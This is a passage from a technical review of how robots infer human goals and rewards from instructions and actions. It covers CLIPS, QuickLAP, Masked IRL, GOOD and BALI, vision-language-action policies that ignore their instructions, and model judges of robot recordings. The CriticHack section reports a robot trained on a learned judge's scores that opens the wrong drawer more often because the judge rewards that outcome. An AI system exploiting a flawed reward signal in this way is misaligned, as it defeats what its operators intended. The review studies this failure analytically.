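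CLIPS then takes the action with the lowest expected cost across the goals that are still plausible. When a person asked it to unlock a red door and there were two, it chose the one that led to both of the likely gems. It also infers a little of the reward function. In the gem game, it considered four sets of action costs, because people may want to do more or less of the work than the most efficient plan would give them.

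### Why the robot's own actions are not evidence

The joint plan includes the robot's actions, but the robot should not treat its own actions as evidence about the person's goal. Suppose the person wants either a nearby gem, which they can get without help, or a locked one, which requires help. At each step, the robot waits with probability 0.9 under the plan for the nearby gem and 0.1 under the plan for the locked gem. Now suppose the robot waits for two steps because it isn't sure what to do. If it counted that waiting as evidence, its belief that the person wants the nearby gem would rise from 0.5 to 0.81/(0.81 + 0.01), or about 0.99, and it would never help.

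The robot waited because of its own uncertainty, not because of what the person wants. CLIPS therefore leaves the probability of the robot's actions out of the product. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues justify this with the *do-operator*, a notation from the study of causation. It marks an action as an intervention, which means that the action should not be used to infer its causes. The robot still accounts for what its actions change, such as which doors are now open.

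An outside observer, by contrast, can learn about the team's plan from the actions of a robot that follows it. Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, in *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions*, modelled such an observer in the same game and used both players' actions as evidence. They also had 120 people watch the scenes, half of them without the instruction. The model's inferences correlated with people's at 0.965 when both had the instruction and 0.925 when neither did.

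In one scene, the person asked the robot to unlock a blue door but could have reached the green gem without help. People who saw the request immediately doubted that the green gem was the goal. Those who saw only the movements did not reach similar conclusions until step 30, when the robot unlocked the door.

### How well CLIPS infers goals

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues wrote 30 problems for the gem game and gave 15 of them to each of 100 people. For each method, the table shows the average probability assigned to the true gem, how much of the ideal help the method offered, and how closely its probabilities for the possible goals matched the average person's.

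| | Probability on the true goal | Share of the ideal help offered | Correlation with people's goal inferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.67 | 85% | – |
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 97% | 0.93 |
| CLIPS with language only | 0.55 | 83% | 0.74 |
| CLIPS with actions only | 0.31 | 40% | 0.15 |
| GPT-4V | 0.29 | 37% | 0.10 |

The few steps people took before speaking were weak evidence by themselves, since random guessing would give the true gem a probability of 0.25. Combined with the request, they raised the probability from 0.55 to 0.74. No method could reach 1, because some problems leave several gems plausible. The correlation of 0.93 is strong, given that the median participant's answers correlated with the average at only 0.85.

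In VirtualHome, a simulated household with 6 to 12 possible goals, CLIPS assigned a probability of 0.63 to the true goal, compared with 0.37 from language alone and 0.25 from actions alone.

The comparison with GPT-4V is out of date. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues used a preview version from November 2023, showed it only the last frame of each scene and gave it no examples. It misread the pictures, sometimes reporting labels that weren't there or missing which gems were behind which doors, so its score mostly reflects errors in reading the images. Better image recognition may not be enough, though, since GPT-5 also struggled to infer goals from the household scenes that Hosseynzadeh and colleagues described in text.

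A more lasting limitation of CLIPS is how much its designers must supply. They listed the possible goals and decided which actions people would mention. The system also checks every goal and command in turn, which becomes impractical as the lists grow.

### Correcting a car by hand and by voice

Once the person has the gem, the inferred goal is no longer needed. A driver who wants to keep clear of cones will want that on other roads too, so *QuickLAP* infers reward weights. It assumes a linear reward θ·Φ(ξ), where θ is the vector of weights and Φ(ξ) is the features of trajectory ξ. ΔΦ is the features of the trajectory after the driver's correction minus those of the trajectory the car had planned. Earlier methods that learn from corrections alone add a multiple of ΔΦ to the weights. Every feature that changed therefore gets a new weight, including any that the driver changed by accident.

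The direct way to include the sentence would be to model how probable it is for a driver with given weights who has just made this correction. The QuickLAP researchers consider that infeasible for free-form speech and use a language model, GPT-4o, as an interpreter instead. A first query marks which features the sentence concerns. A second query proposes a shift μᵢ in each weight, along with a confidence mᵢ between 0 and 1. QuickLAP treats the proposed shift as a noisy reading of the gap between the true weight θᵢ and the current estimate θ̂ᵢ:

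$$\mu_i \sim \mathcal{N}(\theta_i - \hat\theta_i,\ \sigma_i^2), \qquad \sigma_i = k\,\frac{1 - m_i}{m_i + \epsilon}$$

Here k sets the scale and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. High confidence means little noise. The most probable new weight is then the old one plus a weighted average of what the words and the hand suggest:

$$\hat\theta_i^{\text{new}} = \hat\theta_i + w_i\,\mu_i + (1 - w_i)\,v_i\,\Delta\Phi_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{v_i}{v_i + \sigma_i^2}$$

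The number vᵢ sets how freely a weight can change. It is about 1 for features the sentence is about and almost 0 for the rest.

Suppose the weights on cone distance and lane position both start at 1. The driver's turn raises the cone feature by 0.4 and lowers the lane feature by 0.3. After "stay away from the cones", the language model marks only the cone feature as relevant and proposes raising its weight by 2. With k = 1, the results are:

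| Evidence | Weight on cone distance | Weight on lane position |
|---|---|---|
| Correction only | 1.40 | 0.70 |
| Both, confidence 0.2 | 1.49 | 1.00 |
| Both, confidence 0.5 | 2.20 | 1.00 |
| Both, confidence 0.8 | 2.91 | 1.00 |

The sentence protects the lane weight in every case, and the confidence determines how far the cone weight moves. The software also caps each proposed shift at five times the change in the feature, which is exactly 2 here. As a result, words about a feature that the correction left unchanged have no effect.

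The QuickLAP researchers measured the squared difference between the true and learned weights after rescaling both. In four simulated driving scenes, QuickLAP reduced this error by 70%, 87%, 23% and 35% compared with corrections alone. The paper's headline figure is a reduction of more than 70%, but only the two scenes without other cars reached that level. In a simulated arm task, the reduction was 56%. Vague instructions helped less than specific ones. Averaged across the driving scenes, the error was 0.51 with corrections alone, 0.28 with "Be careful" and 0.17 with "Steer clear of the cone".

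Most of the benefit came from the shifts the language model proposed. When the system used the sentence only to decide which weights a correction could change, the error in the arm task barely fell (from 0.102 to 0.100). A version that used only those shifts did about as well as the full system in simulation, though its prompts still described the correction.

Fifteen non-experts watched how a simulated car should drive, then taught it with a steering wheel and their voice. The full system learned significantly more accurate weights than either corrections or language alone, and participants preferred it to both. They also rated it more understandable and more collaborative than learning from corrections alone, but not significantly easier to use or more predictable. In an earlier pilot, 12 experts taught a robot arm about equally well with the full system and with language alone.

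The researchers attribute the difference to how ordinary people talk. The simulated sentences mostly concerned the cone, which is one of the features, whereas the non-experts said things like "move to the right lane", which doesn't correspond to any feature. The language model's confidence should be low for such instructions, so the update relies more on the steering. One participant told the car to "stay away" from an obstacle while mistakenly steering towards it. Combining the instruction with the steering kept the system from learning the wrong lesson, as it would have from the steering alone.

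### Whether this is still inference from a choice

QuickLAP's treatment of the correction is a version of Boltzmann-rational choice, with a penalty for effort. Its treatment of the sentence can be written in the same form. The Gaussian formula gives a proposed shift a probability proportional to

$$\exp\left(-\beta\,[\mu_i - (\theta_i - \hat\theta_i)]^2\right), \qquad \beta = \frac{1}{2\sigma_i^2}$$

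This describes a speaker who chooses among all possible shifts, prefers those closest to the truth, and becomes more reliable as the language model's confidence rises. The denominator of the speaker's choice probability is the same for every θ, so it cancels in Bayes' rule. In the rug example, the denominator let the robot tell two of the owners apart. QuickLAP's formula therefore can't use what the driver left unsaid as evidence. The language model may make such inferences when it proposes a shift, but nobody can see whether it did or which alternatives it considered.

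"Translation" would be a more accurate name for this part of QuickLAP. A model of the speaker predicts what people will say, and researchers can test those predictions against what people actually say. Because QuickLAP predicts only the language model's output, testing it requires people whose true reward weights are already known.

The method therefore depends heavily on the confidence scores. The researchers assume that the shifts are right on average and that the confidences reflect how far off each shift is likely to be, but they did not test what happens when the scores are wrong. In the example above, suppose the correction alone was right and the cone weight should be 1.4. If the language model still proposes a shift of 2, a confidence of 0.2 gives a weight of 1.49, which is close to the right value. A confidence of 0.8 gives 2.91, and the car will swerve around cones much more widely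 than the driver wants.

The formula that turns confidence into noise magnifies such errors. Raising the confidence from 0.2 to 0.8 reduces the assumed variance by a factor of 256, a figure that doesn't come from the data. A developer could instead measure the noise by collecting sentences from people with known weights and recording how far off the proposals are at each confidence level.

The words and the correction aren't independent, either. The prompts tell the language model how each feature changed, and the second one gives the weights after the physical correction. Without this context, the language model couldn't tell what "Stay away!" referred to, and errors were much larger. But the context also allows a clumsy correction to distort both parts of the average. QuickLAP keeps only a single best estimate and doesn't become more certain with experience, so a slip on the fiftieth correction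 can move the weights as far as one on the first.

### Using words to find out what matters

*Masked IRL* uses language more narrowly, to indicate which parts of the scene matter, and learns from demonstrations how they matter. In its experiments, a robot arm hands over a coffee mug near a person, a laptop and a table. Nineteen numbers describe each state, including the positions of the gripper and each object. A neural network takes these numbers and the instruction as input and outputs a reward.

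With few demonstrations, such a network easily learns the wrong thing. If the person happened to stand on the left in every demonstration about the laptop, the network may learn to reward staying on the right. For "Stay away from the laptop", a language model therefore marks the positions of the gripper and the laptop as relevant (zⱼ = 1) and everything else as irrelevant (zⱼ = 0). Training then adds a penalty to the usual objective for matching the demonstrations:

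$$L = L_{\text{demo}} + \eta \sum_{s} \sum_{j} (1 - z_j)\,\bigl|r(s^{(j)} \mid \lambda) - r(s \mid \lambda)\bigr|$$

The state s⁽ʲ⁾ is s with random noise in its jth number, and η sets the strength of the penalty. If the sentence is about the laptop, the loss goes up when moving the person changes the reward.

Deleting the irrelevant numbers would be simpler, but then one wrong mark would hide something important from the network. In simulation, deletion worked when the marks were perfect but did poorly when they came from the language model. The penalty worked with both kinds of marks. A network that received the sentence without marks needed up to 4.7 times as many demonstrations to do equally well.

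When an instruction is vague, *Masked IRL* uses the demonstration to clarify it. Someone might say "Stay away" without naming an object, or "Table" without saying whether to stay close to it or keep away. GPT-5 receives these words, the demonstration, and the shortest path between the demonstration's start and end points, then proposes complete commands that would explain why the two paths differ. Its proposals included the right command 76.4% of the time.

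Clarifying the sentences also improved the marks. With vague sentences, only 53% of the numbers the language model marked as relevant were relevant. This rose to 71% after clarification, compared with 79% for sentences that were clear from the start. The share of relevant numbers it found fell slightly, from 91% to 88%. On preferences the network hadn't seen in training, clarified sentences led to better rewards, but the researchers trained on the most accurate of five rounds of clarification, which makes the result look somewhat better than it should.

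They also tested the system, without further training, on 1,200 demonstrations that two experts gave by guiding a real arm. The trajectories it picked using its learned rewards fell short of the best available, but the gap was 44.8% smaller than for the network without marks. With perfect marks, the gap would have been 59.4% smaller, so better marking could still help.

### Goals that nobody listed in advance

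Each of these systems starts with a list of gems, household tasks or features. But a shopper who says "I need ingredients for a cake" may want any of countless cakes and may not have decided which. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) therefore represents goals as ordinary text. The shopper's goal might start as "buy cake ingredients", become "vanilla cake for 12" and later gain the condition "no dairy".

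Their system, GOOD, works only from dialogue. After each exchange, a language model proposes new sets of goals and the system drops unlikely ones. In one version, the language model then compares pairs of goal sets and judges which is more likely given the conversation. A winner gets two points for winning and a loser two points for losing. If W and L are a set's points for winning and losing, its score is

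$$\frac{W + 1}{W + L + 2}$$

The system acts on goal sets that score at least 0.85 with low enough variance. Three wins in a row are enough, since they give a score of 7/8, or 0.875. The score measures how consistently the language model prefers one goal set to others, not how probable the goal is. If the language model misinterprets the shopper, further comparisons may only make the system more confident in the mistake.

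Ma and colleagues tested the ranking on 30 multiple-choice questions. When the right answer was among the 20 candidates, pairwise comparison always found it, while asking the language model directly for the most likely candidate worked about 60% of the time. When a language model had to write the candidates, accuracy fell to 33%, close to the 37% it got by answering the questions directly. The hard part is generating the right goal, much as a robot may fail to generate the other instructions a speaker could have given.

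In simulated shopping, household and coding tasks, at least one configuration of GOOD matched or beat systems that kept no explicit list of goals, at a somewhat higher cost per round. This is weak evidence, because there were seven configurations to pick from and language models simulated the users and judged the results. In a small check, human judges ranked the methods much as the language models did.

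*Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) adds actions to this approach. In its system, BALI, a person states a loose preference, such as "I want a quick Italian dinner", and starts cooking. A language model summarises what the person has said and done, and proposes a changing list of dishes. A second model scores how well each possible action fits each dish and each stated preference. BALI adds up these scores, looks a few steps ahead and takes the first action of the best sequence.

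BALI also asks a question when its uncertainty is high enough compared with the maximum possible for that number of dishes. The threshold jumps after each question and then gradually falls, so that the robot doesn't ask too often. It picks the question whose answers would reduce its uncertainty most on average, such as "Warm or chilled?" if the candidates are oatmeal and a fruit parfait. But the rule ignores whether the answer would change what the robot does next. A robot that is unsure whether the cook wants red or white sauce may interrupt while both dishes still need only boiling water.

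Ghose and colleagues ran 967 simulated meals with 30 recipes that the robot didn't know in advance. A recipe took 23 steps on average, and the simulated cooks made no mistakes, so the robot caused any extra steps.

| Method | Best guess correct | Correct dish in top three | Extra steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions only | 49.8% | 87.3% | 11.8 |
| GOOD (dialogue only) | 56.7% | 89.8% | 13.4 |
| BALI without questions | 57.5% | 98.1% | 4.9 |
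| BALI with questions | 75.2% | 98.8% | 4.1 |
| BALI with questions and a larger language model | 78.9% | 98.9% | 3.1 |

Combining words with actions hardly improved the best guess, but the robot wasted far fewer steps. Part of that reduction may come from planning, since GOOD doesn't look ahead. But the method that used only actions did look ahead and still wasted nearly 12 steps. Most of the improvement in the best guess came from asking questions, and BALI needed only about two per meal. When Ghose and colleagues let BALI ask questions and gave it the list of recipes and many ways of preparing each, its best guess was correct 95% of the time and it wasted no steps.

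The researchers also tried BALI on a real robot with three members of their research group, who had to announce each action aloud. One asked for "something healthy" and began fetching vegetables. The robot asked whether the dish would go in the pan or the bowl, learned it was the bowl, and helped make a salad, though it also poured in unwanted oil. Another wanted "something quick" and started on a smoothie, and the robot switched on the blender before all the ingredients were in. The robot took 12 to 14 seconds to decide on each step.

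## How machines learn which behaviour a sentence describes

Jeon and colleagues assume that the robot already has the consistent set for every instruction. A real robot has only words and camera images, so it must learn which trajectories go with which words. It can learn to produce trajectories that fit a sentence or to tell whether a given trajectory fits, but learning one skill doesn't guarantee the other. A robot may recognise a neatly folded shirt without being able to fold one, and a robot that always takes the same route round the rug may not recognise that other routes also comply.

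Either skill gives an estimate of an instruction's expected reward. A *sampler* produces n trajectories from ψ(λ), and the robot averages their rewards:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \psi(\lambda)}[r(\xi)] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} r(\xi_j), \qquad \xi_j \sim \psi(\lambda)$$

A *judge* estimates any trajectory's degree of compliance, g_λ(ξ). The robot collects trajectories from some default distribution p₀ and takes a weighted average:

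$$\mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \psi(\lambda)}[r(\xi)] \approx \frac{\sum_j g_\lambda(\xi_j)\, r(\xi_j)}{\sum_j g_\lambda(\xi_j)}, \qquad \xi_j \sim p_0$$

With a judge, the robot can score the same n trajectories against every instruction in the choice set, whereas a sampler has to produce new ones for each instruction. But the n trajectories have to include some that comply with the instruction. On the open floor with the sofa, only about one random action sequence in 1,700 ends at the sofa. Suppose a judge accepts every sequence that ends there and mistakenly accepts 1% of the rest. It then accepts about 17 wrong sequences for every right one, and the estimated value of "go to the sofa" drops from b to about b/18.

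A sampler avoids that problem but confuses what a sentence means with how well the robot can carry it out. If a robot spills the coffee in a fifth of its runs, its estimate of what "bring me the coffee" describes includes those spills, although the speaker had none in mind.

### From parsers to neural networks

Early systems used hand-built structure to connect words to the world. Stefanie Tellex and colleagues (2011) introduced *generalized grounding graphs* and tested them on commands for a robotic forklift. Their system split a command such as "put the pallet on the truck" into grammatical phrases, estimated how well each phrase matched an object, place, path or action, and searched for the most probable combination of matches. Cynthia Matuszek and colleagues (2012) instead learned a *semantic parser*, which translated route directions into small programs that a robot could run.

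Both approaches relied on a fixed stock of concepts. From the mid-2010s, researchers trained neural networks to turn words and observations directly into actions, without an intermediate program. In 2023, Google's RT-2 started from a network that had already learned from images and text on the web. The usual method since then, as *SAFE* (2025) describes it, is to add a component that outputs movements to such a vision-language model and train the result on a large collection of robot recordings. In mid-2025, most of the leading *vision-language-action policies*, as these networks are called, succeeded 30% to 60% of the time when real robots received unfamiliar instructions.

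### Robot policies as samplers

Running such a policy with the instruction λ produces a trajectory, but the policy can serve as a ready-made sampler of ψ(λ) only if the words determine what the robot does.

In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested two vision-language-action policies (π0.5 and GR00T N1.7) and two *world-action models*, which also learn how scenes change over time. They kept each scene the same but changed the instruction to name another object that the robot could see and reach. The table shows how often the robot made a committed attempt at each object.

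| Policy | Setting | Newly named object | Original object |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | Simulation | 13.0% | 86.5% |
| GR00T N1.7 | Simulation | 1.3% | 96.5% |
| FastWAM | Simulation | 0.5% | 98.3% |
| LingBot-VA | Simulation | 1.8% | 96.3% |
| π0.5 | Real robot | 10.8% | 80.8% |
| GR00T N1.7 | Real robot | 4.2% | 94.2% |

The words did have some effect. When Jiang and colleagues replaced the whole instruction with a random sentence, π0.5's success rate on the original tasks in the simulated scenes fell from 98.2% to 64.9%. On another set of tasks, which all share one scene, it fell from 98.0% to 11.7%, presumably because the scene alone doesn't identify the task.

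The likely cause is the training data. If each scene comes with one task, a policy can imitate the recordings well without using the instruction. *Language2Drive* (2026) describes the same risk for driving, where each scene may have a single expert trajectory and an instruction describing it. In *LangForce* (2026), a policy that never received instructions succeeded on 44.6% of kitchen tasks, compared with 47.8% for one that did.

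For reward learning, this failure is less harmful than it sounds. Suppose a policy follows the words in a share ε of its runs and otherwise does whatever is usual in that scene, which has reward c(r). The robot's estimate for an instruction is then

$$\varepsilon\, \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \psi(\lambda)}[r(\xi)] + (1 - \varepsilon)\, c(r)$$

Since c(r) is the same for every instruction, it cancels when the robot compares them, leaving the correct formula with β replaced by εβ. If π0.5's 13% carried over to the rug example, β would fall from 2 to 0.26. The robot would then learn very little from "avoid the rug", though nothing false. The probabilities of the three owners, (2, 1), (0, 1) and (2, 0), would move from one third each to 0.344, 0.314 and 0.342.

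Errors that differ from one instruction to the next do more damage. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) swapped the positions of the requested object and another object without changing the instruction. Five of six policies almost always closed the gripper where the requested object had stood during training. The sixth, π0.5, usually did the same, but it reached the moved object in 42 of 200 episodes.

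Zhang and colleagues then kept the scene and requested a different object. Three policies went to the scene's original target. The other three, including π0.5 in most episodes, went where the newly requested object had stood in training. Jiang and colleagues, however, found that π0.5 mostly went for the original target. The two studies may have used different combinations of scene and request, which could explain the difference. In both studies, π0.5 usually failed to reach the requested object.

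The network may still represent the correct meaning. In π0.5, attention from the object's name followed the object when it was moved. When Zhang and colleagues blocked the route by which words influence actions through the image, successful reaches, counted more strictly, fell from 29 in 200 to none. When they blocked the direct route from words to actions, reaches rose to 64. In a larger test, strengthening the image route and suppressing the direct one raised the rate of reaching moved objects from 22.0% to 52.6% without retraining. Jiang and colleagues could also recover the requested target from the policies' internal representations with high accuracy. A robot might therefore estimate a sentence's meaning better from these representations than from its own movements.

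### Rewording, negation and manner

A policy that ignores its instructions passes any test that only rewords them. In *Colosseum V2* (2026), paraphrasing the instructions for one-armed tasks changed the success rate of a policy called ACT by less than 1%, and the researchers suspect that ACT ignores the instructions. The success rate of another policy, π0.5, fell by 19% on the same tasks. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) likewise attributes much of the apparent robustness of earlier policies to their ignoring the words.

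When a policy does use the words of an instruction, small changes in wording can greatly affect its success. Watts and Cui (2026), in *Rephrase Before You Act*, found that π0.5 turned on a simulated stove every time for "switch on the stove" but only 2% of the time for "switch on the hot plate". They compared success rates for 426 pairs of wordings. On tasks from the policy's final round of training, 44% of pairs differed significantly, by at least 18 percentage points, while on other tasks only 5% did. Convoluted wording cut success on the final-round tasks from 97% to 47% and made no measurable difference on the others.

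A robot that used this policy as its sampler would value "switch on the hot plate" at 2% of "switch on the stove", and so conclude that someone who said "hot plate" probably didn't much want the stove on. Rewriting instructions before grounding them could prevent some of these errors. Watts and Cui gave a language model wordings that had worked or failed and had it derive rewriting rules, such as keeping "plate" and never using "dish". The rules raised π0.5's success on trained tasks from 93.6% to 97.8%.

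"Avoid the rug" depends on negation, which these policies handle worst. In *Tell Robot What Not to Do*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) paired ordinary instructions with negated ones such as "place any food except the chips on the plate". A run counted as a success only if the robot completed the task and respected the exclusion. In simulation, π0.5 succeeded on 92.77% of the ordinary instructions and 2.60% of the negated ones. On a real arm, the figures were 91.6% and 12.4%. Scores this low suggest that the robot often went for the object it was supposed to leave alone.

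Training on recordings of negated tasks raised the score in simulation to 88.60%. Li and colleagues reached 88.45% without such recordings. They added layers to the model and trained them to treat each negated sentence like an ordinary sentence describing behaviour that satisfies it. But their method adapts a policy to a given set of negated instructions, so the result doesn't show that π0.5 would understand a new prohibition.

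If the robot is already on an errand, "avoid the rug" is also about how to do the task. *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (2026) tests such instructions, including ones about which path to take. The instructions generally failed to improve success, even in policies designed to follow instructions better, and frequent interventions lowered success substantially. Directions might work better than prohibitions. Wulff (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, found that direction words affected action generation in π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 much more than synonyms did.

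### Models that judge a recording

A vision-language model can judge whether a recording shows an instruction being carried out, given the instruction and frames from the recording. *TOPReward* (Chen, Harrison and colleagues, 2026) presents the model with the statement that the video completes the task and measures the probability that its next word is "True". That probability can serve directly as g_λ(ξ). *TOPReward* also scores each video against the right instruction and several wrong ones, to check that the probability depends on the instruction and not just on how finished the scene looks. The scores distinguished the right instructions from the wrong ones.

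Judges make many mistakes on unfamiliar material. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 judges on 2,197 robot attempts from 14 sources. The best judge's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures, was 0.77, where guessing gives 0.5. Judges did well when the outcome depended on which object had moved, but were close to chance when it depended on whether two things touched. When the evidence was ambiguous, they tended to call the attempt a success. GPT-5 erred the other way in *OSCAR* (2026), rejecting 90% of failures but also about a third of successes, so a designer can't assume that the bias is always in the same direction.

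Newer models do better on some material. Chen (2026) reports in *RoboJev* that GPT-6 Astra reached a balanced accuracy of 93.3% on one type of robot arm. Chen's own judge, trained on recordings of that arm, reached 95.2% on it, but only 78.2% on laboratories and robots outside its robot-specific training.

These tests mostly ask whether a task is complete at the end, whereas "avoid the rug" applies to every moment. RoboJev uses ten evenly spaced frames from the main camera. On a one-minute trip these are almost seven seconds apart, so if a robot spent three seconds on the rug, no frame would show it more than half the time. If the robot has a map, a program can check every step instead. In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior*, a language model writes code to compute a new feature when a person's correction calls for one. Distance to the rug could be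 such a feature.

Training a judge also requires examples of failure, which robot recordings rarely contain. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) turned successful examples into failed ones by keeping the video and changing the instruction. Their two judges ranked first and fourth among 22 models on their own benchmark. In separate simulations, robots trained with more accurate judges tended to behave better (a correlation of 0.83).

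Rewording an instruction can change a model's verdict on the same video. In *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026) scored 2,390 real trajectories with 21,673 paraphrases of their instructions. Some paraphrases changed the verdict from failure to success. Larger models and explicit reasoning did not reliably reduce this inconsistency, but models trained specifically to score robot behaviour were much more consistent. Consistent verdicts can still be wrong, and in *FailBench* the specialised judges did worse than almost all the general ones.

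### A shared space for sentences and trajectories

A network can also turn each sentence and each trajectory into a list of numbers, z(λ) and z(ξ), and train so that the lists match when the two belong together. Yang and colleagues' system for comparative remarks uses a space of this sort. It gives the grounding

$$\psi(\xi \mid \lambda) \propto p_0(\xi)\, \exp\left(z(\lambda) \cdot z(\xi)\right)$$

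The robot can use the similarity score to judge how well a trajectory matches the sentence, or it can sample trajectories by retrieving stored ones that lie close to the sentence in the space. It can retrieve only trajectories already in the collection.

Distances between behaviours can also be used to test whether a policy follows language. *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) compares the actions a policy produces for a paraphrase with those it produces for the standard instruction of every task in the same scene. In all three policies tested, the closest match was the right task more often than chance. The network retained information about the task after rewording, but the part that produces actions did not use it correctly. Replacing one internal feature with its counterpart from the standard wording raised success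 from 60% to 96%.

A common way to learn a shared space is *contrastive* training, in which the network learns to pick the trajectory ξ that matches a sentence λ from a group. With enough data, its similarity score approaches the logarithm of P(ξ | λ)/P(ξ), up to a constant for each sentence. The score therefore measures how much more common a trajectory is with the sentence than it is overall, which helps with a flaw in human recordings.

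### When recordings mix meaning with preference

People who follow an instruction also pursue their other wishes. Someone who avoids a rug still wants to get across the room, keep the coffee in the cup and not bump into the cat. A network that learns from recordings therefore learns something like

$$\hat\psi(\xi \mid \lambda) \propto \mathbb{1}[\xi \in G(\lambda)]\, h(\xi)$$

where h(ξ) is how often people choose the trajectory ξ in that situation.

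"Avoid the rug" covers two trajectories, staying put and going round the rug to the goal. If 90% of the people who avoided the rug in the recordings went round it, the instruction is worth 0.9b under the learned grounding, instead of 0.5b under the uniform grounding. This is often an improvement, because few people who say "avoid the rug" want the robot to freeze, and the robot can learn that default from the recordings without anyone specifying it.

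But the robot's prior may already include the same preference. Suppose that 90% of owners want the robot at the goal (b = 1) and the rest would rather it stayed (b = −1). The owner says "avoid the rug" when the only alternative was "stay", with β = 2. The uniform grounding raises the probability that the owner wants the robot at the goal from 0.90 to 0.96. The learned grounding raises it to 0.98, leaving less than half as much doubt as the uniform grounding does, because the calculation counts the common preference in both the prior and the grounding. The 0.98 is correct if owners expect the robot to behave like the people in the recordings, but overconfident if they think only about what their words rule out.

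This hurts owners with unusual wishes. Under the learned grounding, an owner who wants the robot to stay has a 14% chance of saying "avoid the rug", compared with 27% under the uniform one. When such an owner does say it, the robot is more certain of the wrong conclusion. If everyone in the recordings went round the rug, the robot would never consider staying as a way to comply. And if everyone carried cups at the same brisk pace whatever the instruction, the robot could not learn from an owner's choice among those instructions that the owner prefers a slower robot.

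A policy that responds only to the scene is an extreme case of the same flaw. In its training data, h(ξ) is so concentrated on one task per scene that the instruction hardly changes the distribution.

The contrastive ratio can separate what an instruction means from what people do by default. Suppose 50% of people cross the rug without any instruction, 45% go round and 5% stay. Among those who avoid the rug, 90% go round and 10% stay. Dividing gives 0.90/0.45 = 2 for going round and 0.10/0.05 = 2 for staying, so both again count equally. Dividing also removes the sensible default preference for going round, and the ratio is unreliable for behaviour that appears in only a few recordings. A designer could instead keep h as a separate default and leave it out when the prior already contains the same preference.

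### How a wrong grounding becomes a wrong reward

Suppose the robot's grounding misses the negation, as π0.5 often did in Li and colleagues' tests, and interprets "avoid the rug" as "take the route across it". The instruction is then worth b − a instead of b/2. The other two instructions in the original example keep their values, and β = 2.

| Grounding of "avoid the rug" | (2, 1) | (0, 1) | (2, 0) |
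|---|---|---|---|
| Correct: stay or go round | 0.447 | 0.190 | 0.363 |
| Wrong: go across | 0.116 | 0.855 | 0.029 |

The robot is now 86% sure that the owner doesn't mind wheels on the rug. Its average estimate of a falls to 0.29, compared with 1.62 under the correct grounding. In the living room, a robot that plans with this reward still goes round the rug, because the detour there carries no penalty and even a slight dislike of crossing makes going round the better choice. In the bedroom, where the detour carries a penalty of 1.5, it expects crossing to be worth 2.71 and drives over the rug. Testing the robot only in the living room, where the owner spoke, would not reveal the error.

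A partly wrong grounding can also have this effect. If the robot believes that some of the trajectories covered by "avoid the rug" cross it, and that the rest are split equally between staying and going round, then once the share that cross passes about 27%, the instruction makes the robot more confident, rather than less, that the owner doesn't care.

Whether a judge's mistakes reach that point depends on which recordings the robot shows it. Suppose a judge is right about 77% of compliant recordings and 77% of non-compliant ones. If a third of the recordings show the robot crossing the rug, 13% of those the judge accepts will too, and the probability that the owner doesn't mind is 0.247. If nine in ten show it crossing the rug, the share among accepted recordings rises to 73% and the probability to 0.693.

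In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when a robot trains on a judge's scores. The robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. Training with a judge called Robometer raised its success rate by 10.2 percentage points from 17.2%, but also raised the rate of opening the wrong drawer by 10.9 points from 14.1%. Training on the simulator's record of success raised the success rate by 13.9 points and left wrong-drawer openings about the same. On a real arm, the policy trained with the judge opened the wrong drawer in 24.2% of trials, compared with 8.3% before that training.

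The judge scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time, but only 54% of the time when the failure was opening the wrong drawer. The overall figure was higher because most failures were attempts that got nowhere. Training makes an outcome more common if it scores above the outcomes it replaces, and opening the wrong drawer scored well above getting nowhere. Luo and colleagues reduced the problem by scoring each run on images altered to return every object the instruction didn't name to its starting position. Success then rose by 14.1 points, while wrong-drawer openings rose by only 1.9 points, too little to distinguish from no change.

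### Calibration and asking

A judge is *calibrated* if it is right about 90% of the time when it gives a probability of 0.9. The robot uses these probabilities as weights, so they must be accurate, not just in the right order. Calibration often gets worse in new surroundings. The average gap between RoboJev's probabilities and actual frequencies was 0.032 on the familiar arm and 0.148 in unfamiliar settings. A stricter threshold can help when false positives are the main problem. *VLAW* (2026) accepts a run as successful only if the judge's probability for "yes" exceeds 0.8, which substantially reduced false positives.

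The robot should also carry its doubt about the grounding into its belief about the reward. If ψₖ is one possible grounding and P(k) its probability,

$$P(\lambda \mid r, \Lambda) = \sum_k P(k)\, P(\lambda \mid r, \Lambda, \psi_k)$$

The robot averages likelihoods rather than trajectories because the owner knows what the words mean even if the robot doesn't. If the robot thinks there is a 30% chance that "avoid the rug" means going across it, its beliefs about the three owners become 0.396, 0.292 and 0.312. This conclusion is still in the right direction, but it is much weaker than under the correct grounding.

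The robot can then work out whether to ask what the words mean. Given these beliefs, crossing the bedroom rug has an expected value of 1.58, slightly more than the 1.5 from a detour, so the robot would cross. With a reliable answer, it would take the detour if "avoid" means avoid and cross otherwise, which has an expected value of 1.69. Asking is therefore worthwhile if it reduces the owner's reward by less than about 0.1 units.

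Khan (2026), in *EarlyCommit*, builds a similar choice into a system that picks out an object while a person is still speaking. After each word, the system estimates the probability that each object on the table is the intended one. It commits when the highest probability reaches a threshold τ, waits if there are more words to come, and asks if the sentence ends without a commitment. Before applying the threshold, it adjusts each probability p with a *temperature* T:

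$$\tilde p_i = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

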